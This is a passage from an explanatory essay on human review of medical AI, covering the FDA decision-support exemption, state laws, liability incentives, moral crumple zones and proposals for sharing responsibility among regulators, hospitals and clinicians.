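All three products on the left give a single recommendation. As Price explained, the FDA's 2022 guidance excluded such software from the exemption because people would tend to defer to it. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce the rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the new guidance as letting more products reach the market without FDA review.

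The case for the older rule was mixed. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses made the same mistakes as GPT-4 more often than those who saw one. But software that assesses a patient incorrectly can also wrongly present one option as the only appropriate one.

### Can clinicians check what the FDA expects them to check?

The exemption spares the software FDA review on the condition that a clinician can examine its advice. If she can't do so in practice, patients are protected by neither the FDA's review nor hers.

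She can do it well when the software applies a known rule. For example, if it warns her not to give a certain beta-blocker to a patient with asthma, she can confirm the diagnosis and look up the rule in a minute.

Checking is harder when the software infers a diagnosis. Suppose a woman has palpitations and blood tests that suggest an overactive thyroid. The program recommends that diagnosis and shows the results it used, and the doctor finds that they support it. But the woman takes high doses of biotin, a vitamin sold for hair and nails that can distort some thyroid tests. Nobody has recorded this, so the program can't list it as unexpected data. Even after reviewing the whole basis for the recommendation, the doctor can't see the mistake without asking about supplements.

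Price suggests that clinicians may simply take the first option on a list even when a decision isn't urgent. The FDA accepts that developers may sometimes need usability tests to show that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. A stronger test would include wrong recommendations and count how many the clinicians reject.

The exemption is still reasonable for many products, such as vaccination reminders and drug-interaction warnings. It doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, so device law is one of the unresolved questions about Utah's prescription pilot.

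### The World Health Organization and US states

In its 2021 guidance on AI for health, the World Health Organization (WHO) says that humans should remain in control of medical decisions. It recommends human supervision at several points, including while developers are building a system. WHO guidance doesn't bind governments or hospitals.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) states that the FDA, the EU and the WHO all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. This broadly reflects the spirit of their policies but overstates the legal requirements. Article 14 of the EU AI Act allows oversight without approval of each case, and the FDA's exemption depends on whether a clinician can review the advice, not on proof that she did.

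Some US states require human review for particular tasks:

- **California** (since January 2025): a health insurer can't let AI alone refuse care as medically unnecessary. A qualified clinician must decide.
- **Illinois** (since August 2025): a licensed professional must review and approve any therapy plan that AI generates.
- **Texas** (since September 2025): practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates and tell patients about its use.

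These laws establish who must review the output, but not how many errors that person should catch. Other measures require no review, such as a California disclosure law that Hashem Zikry, a doctor who works for an AI care company, mentions in the Los Angeles Times. Telling a patient about the AI may prompt her to ask questions, but it doesn't give her doctor more time to check its output.

### A doctor who can be wrong either way

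Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a doctor who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees what she considers a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer.

| Doctor's choice | If it is a harmless cyst | If it is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's warning | The patient has an unnecessary biopsy, and possibly further treatment | The patient gets an earlier diagnosis |
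| Override the warning | The patient avoids the biopsy, but the doctor has to justify and document her decision | The diagnosis comes late, and the doctor may be liable |

Accepting the warning is also risky for her, since she would be ordering a biopsy that she believes the patient doesn't need. But dismissing it is riskier, because a patient whose cancer was missed can point to the recorded warning, while a patient who has an unnecessary biopsy may never learn that it was unnecessary.

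This can change her decision. Suppose that 5 of every 100 such nodules are cancer, and that finding a cancer does a patient 10 times as much good as an unnecessary biopsy does harm. Biopsying all 100 patients would then produce 5 × 10 = 50 units of benefit and 95 of harm, so she should override the warning. If fear of a lawsuit makes her count a missed cancer as 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the benefit appears to be 5 × 50 = 250, and she orders biopsies for everyone, deferring to the software even if she doesn't trust it.

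### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Shifting blame this way protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of a person who had limited control over what happened.

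A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention for the crash, but also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little to keep them from becoming complacent, as people predictably do when they monitor an automated system.

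On the sepsis ward, the developer chose how the software interprets a chart, and the hospital chose how many doctors review its alerts. If a doctor signs the wrong order after a one-minute review, the record shows only her signature. Investigators who look no further will probably call for more careful doctors but leave the review time unchanged.

### Can a reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

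Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. The policies can therefore legitimise flawed systems, because officials point to the human reviewer instead of showing that the system is good enough to use.

Suppose a program is wrong in 10% of cases and a reviewer reduces that to 6.8%, as in the earlier example. If doctors working without the program are wrong in only 5% of cases, the hospital has made care less accurate by adopting it, even though the review helps. The hospital would miss this if it looked only at how much the reviewer reduced the program's errors.

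Green's argument doesn't show that human review is useless, and in that example removing the reviewer would make things worse. He proposes that institutions justify using an algorithm, with evidence that their planned oversight works, and then submit the plan for public approval. Hospitals don't usually ask the public to approve software, but they could apply the first requirement by testing doctors with the software before they buy it.

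### Who should carry the responsibility?

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet*, also consider human review largely symbolic. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises their three proposals. Clinicians would treat AI as one voice in a discussion of the case. Communities would have the authority to suspend harmful systems. Legal liability would move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the software.

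Community authority addresses harm that a doctor can't see from individual cases. With it, patients' representatives on a hospital committee could have suspended software like the program Obermeyer studied, which underestimated how ill Black patients were. But they would have needed the results for thousands of patients and somebody to analyse them. They might also suspend a useful system after one widely reported error, so they would need to compare its harm with the harm of working without it. Article 26 already requires hospitals to suspend risky systems, but leaves that decision to the organisation that bought them.

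**Institutional liability** puts the cost of errors on organisations that can prevent them. Suppose another reviewer would cost a hospital $200,000 a year and prevent injuries costing patients $300,000. Hiring her would save the hospital $100,000 if it had to pay for those injuries, but would lose it money if it didn't. However, a hospital that carries all the liability might pressure doctors to follow the software, since an override that goes wrong would be hard to defend in court. The hospital and the developer would also have to settle how to divide the cost.

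Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, focuses on how to divide the work of checking AI among national bodies, hospitals and the clinician with the patient. He argues that clinicians are poorly prepared for the large share of it they now do, and that giving the physician final responsibility doesn't reflect how modern medicine works. The table applies his three levels to the thyroid tool.

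| Who checks | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator or national testing laboratory | Does the tool work? | Measure how often it mistakes cysts for cancer |
| The hospital | Does it work here? | Repeat the test with the hospital's own scanners and patients |
| The doctor | Is it right for this patient? | Compare the warning with the scan, the patient's history and her wishes |

A doctor can reasonably do the last of these if she has enough time. But she can't tell from one patient that the tool is unreliable on a particular scanner. Combining Price's division with institutional liability would make each party answer for what it could have checked. The developer or hospital would answer for an undetected fault in the software, and the doctor for ignoring an allergy written on the chart.

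Abulibdeh and colleagues add that constant human review is unrealistic in many poorer countries, where clinicians have very large numbers of patients. For such settings, Price's earlier work suggests designing some systems to need little from their users. AI may be most valuable where experts are scarce, but expert review is also least likely to be available there.

### What a named clinician offers the patient

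Patients may have good reasons to want a doctor involved even if the doctor doesn't improve the software's accuracy. Price points out that a reviewer can have several purposes. Patients may want someone who puts each patient's outcome ahead of the system's average performance, or may feel that a decision by a machine alone doesn't respect their dignity.

Suppose the patient with the thyroid nodule is 88 and has advanced heart failure. The software recommends a biopsy because the nodule looks suspicious. She tells her doctor that she wants no more procedures. The doctor explains that a thyroid cancer might not trouble her in the time she has left, and they agree to leave the nodule alone. The software may be right about the nodule, but the doctor can listen to her, explain the choice and depart from the usual rule.

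This reply is a strong reason to give patients access to a clinician, but a weak reason to make a clinician approve every output. A doctor can sign 135 orders from a screen without listening to a single patient. A hospital might serve patients better by automating some routine approvals and using the time saved for conversations, as long as patients can reach a doctor with the authority to change the decision. Price notes that physicians may also want to stay in control to protect their jobs and prestige, so their support for human review isn't by itself evidence that patients benefit.
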